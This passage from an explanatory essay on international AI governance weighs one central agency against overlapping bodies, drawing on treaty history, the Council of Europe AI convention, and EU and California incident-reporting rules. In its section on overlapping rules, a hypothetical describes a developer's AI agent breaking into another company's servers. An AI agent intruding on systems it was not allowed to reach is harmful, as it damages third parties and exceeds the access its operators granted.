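A central body has more political power than several separate ones. The WTO is strong enough that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without such a body, nobody has the authority to settle contradictions between treaties. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments were trying to cut under climate agreements. Governments took until 2016 to amend the protocol to phase them down.

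One organisation is also cheaper to run than several, because it needs only one secretariat and one set of AI specialists, who are expensive and hard to find. Small countries and campaign groups can follow one set of meetings more cheaply and easily than a dozen.

A single body would also make it harder to "forum shop", or take an issue to whichever organisation is likely to give the preferred answer. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property out of a UN trade and development body, first to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But Cihon and colleagues think forum shopping is not always harmful. Supporters of a landmine ban left a slow UN forum and had a treaty about a year later.

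### Slow, brittle and shallow

The same strength makes a central body risky. If its founders design it badly, governments may be stuck with it for decades, and its existence gives them an excuse not to build anything better. A public failure could discredit later proposals too. With many bodies, the others can carry on if one fails.

With a single agency, companies that want to influence the rules would have only one organisation to win over. But the largest companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting even if there are several agencies, so having many offers little protection against their influence.

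Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, meaning that an agreement can seldom have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States has since left it twice.

The AI convention involved the same bargain. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI governance* reports that the United States and its non-European allies wanted states to be able to choose how they apply the treaty to companies, and that the EU gave way because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. The other parties accepted weaker rules to secure US membership, but more than two years after signing, the United States has not ratified the treaty and may never do so.

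Some of the risks of centralisation depend on how a treaty is designed. It can be set to expire unless its members renew it, or it can allow them to add and replace parts. START ran for 15 years, with an option to extend it for another five, and let either country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A country could finish a very large training run in far less than six months, so the same notice period in an AI treaty would protect the other members only if the departing country kept to it.

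### The regime complex

By 2024 many analysts expected several institutions to govern AI rather than a single agency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a regime complex of overlapping bodies with none in charge. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, funds and development banks.

Carnegie gives three reasons why having several bodies would suit AI. Separate bodies can work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Membership can vary with the task, so a few countries can handle a sensitive security question while all countries discuss training. Governments can also start with non-binding rules without waiting for a treaty.

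It also predicts gaps, duplication and more competition between rival powers, which can set up new bodies to weaken existing ones. The prediction has held up well. Since 2024 the UN has created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, China has founded WAICO, and the United States has gathered supporters for Pax Silica.

Huw Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, argue for strengthening the existing weak regime complex, because rivalry between states makes an ambitious new institution unrealistic. They would improve coordination among existing bodies and give them more capacity, which would be quicker than founding an agency. But few of these bodies have any power over frontier developers, and better coordination would not give the rest that power.

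The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) calls the present system fragmented and proposes centring it on the UN. It also welcomes China's plan for WAICO, which is outside the UN and so can add to the fragmentation the paper criticises.

The risk management framework that Guterres wants is a partial attempt to combine functions. Combining help with oversight would give countries without frontier AI a reason to join, as it did with the IAEA. Combining scientific assessment with enforcement would be less wise, since a government facing penalties would have a reason to dispute every finding.

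### When AI rules overlap

Defenders of a regime complex can argue that overlap is harmless, or even useful if one body notices what another has missed. Incident reporting is a fair test of this claim. Suppose an American developer that has signed the EU's code of practice learns that its AI agent has broken into another company's servers. Under the code, it should report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days. California's SB-53 normally allows 15 days and defines incidents differently, so a break-in that injures nobody might not count as an incident under the California law.

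A large company can file two reports at little extra expense. The duplication harms the public more, because both regulators may have incomplete records of such incidents, and the country where the servers are might receive no report from either. A shared definition and a common form would fix much of this without a new agency.

Differences in the strength of rules are harder to fix. A country can comply with the AI convention while its rules for companies are much weaker than the EU's. A company could use the difference to decide where to release a product first, even though the two sets of rules do not contradict each other as the ozone and climate rules did.

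Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring whether bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. The record on filling gaps is poor, and governments have found it easier to duplicate popular work than to assign difficult work. The UN, WAICO and others all offer or plan training for countries with few specialists, while the UN panel, the AI convention and WAICO all leave out military AI.
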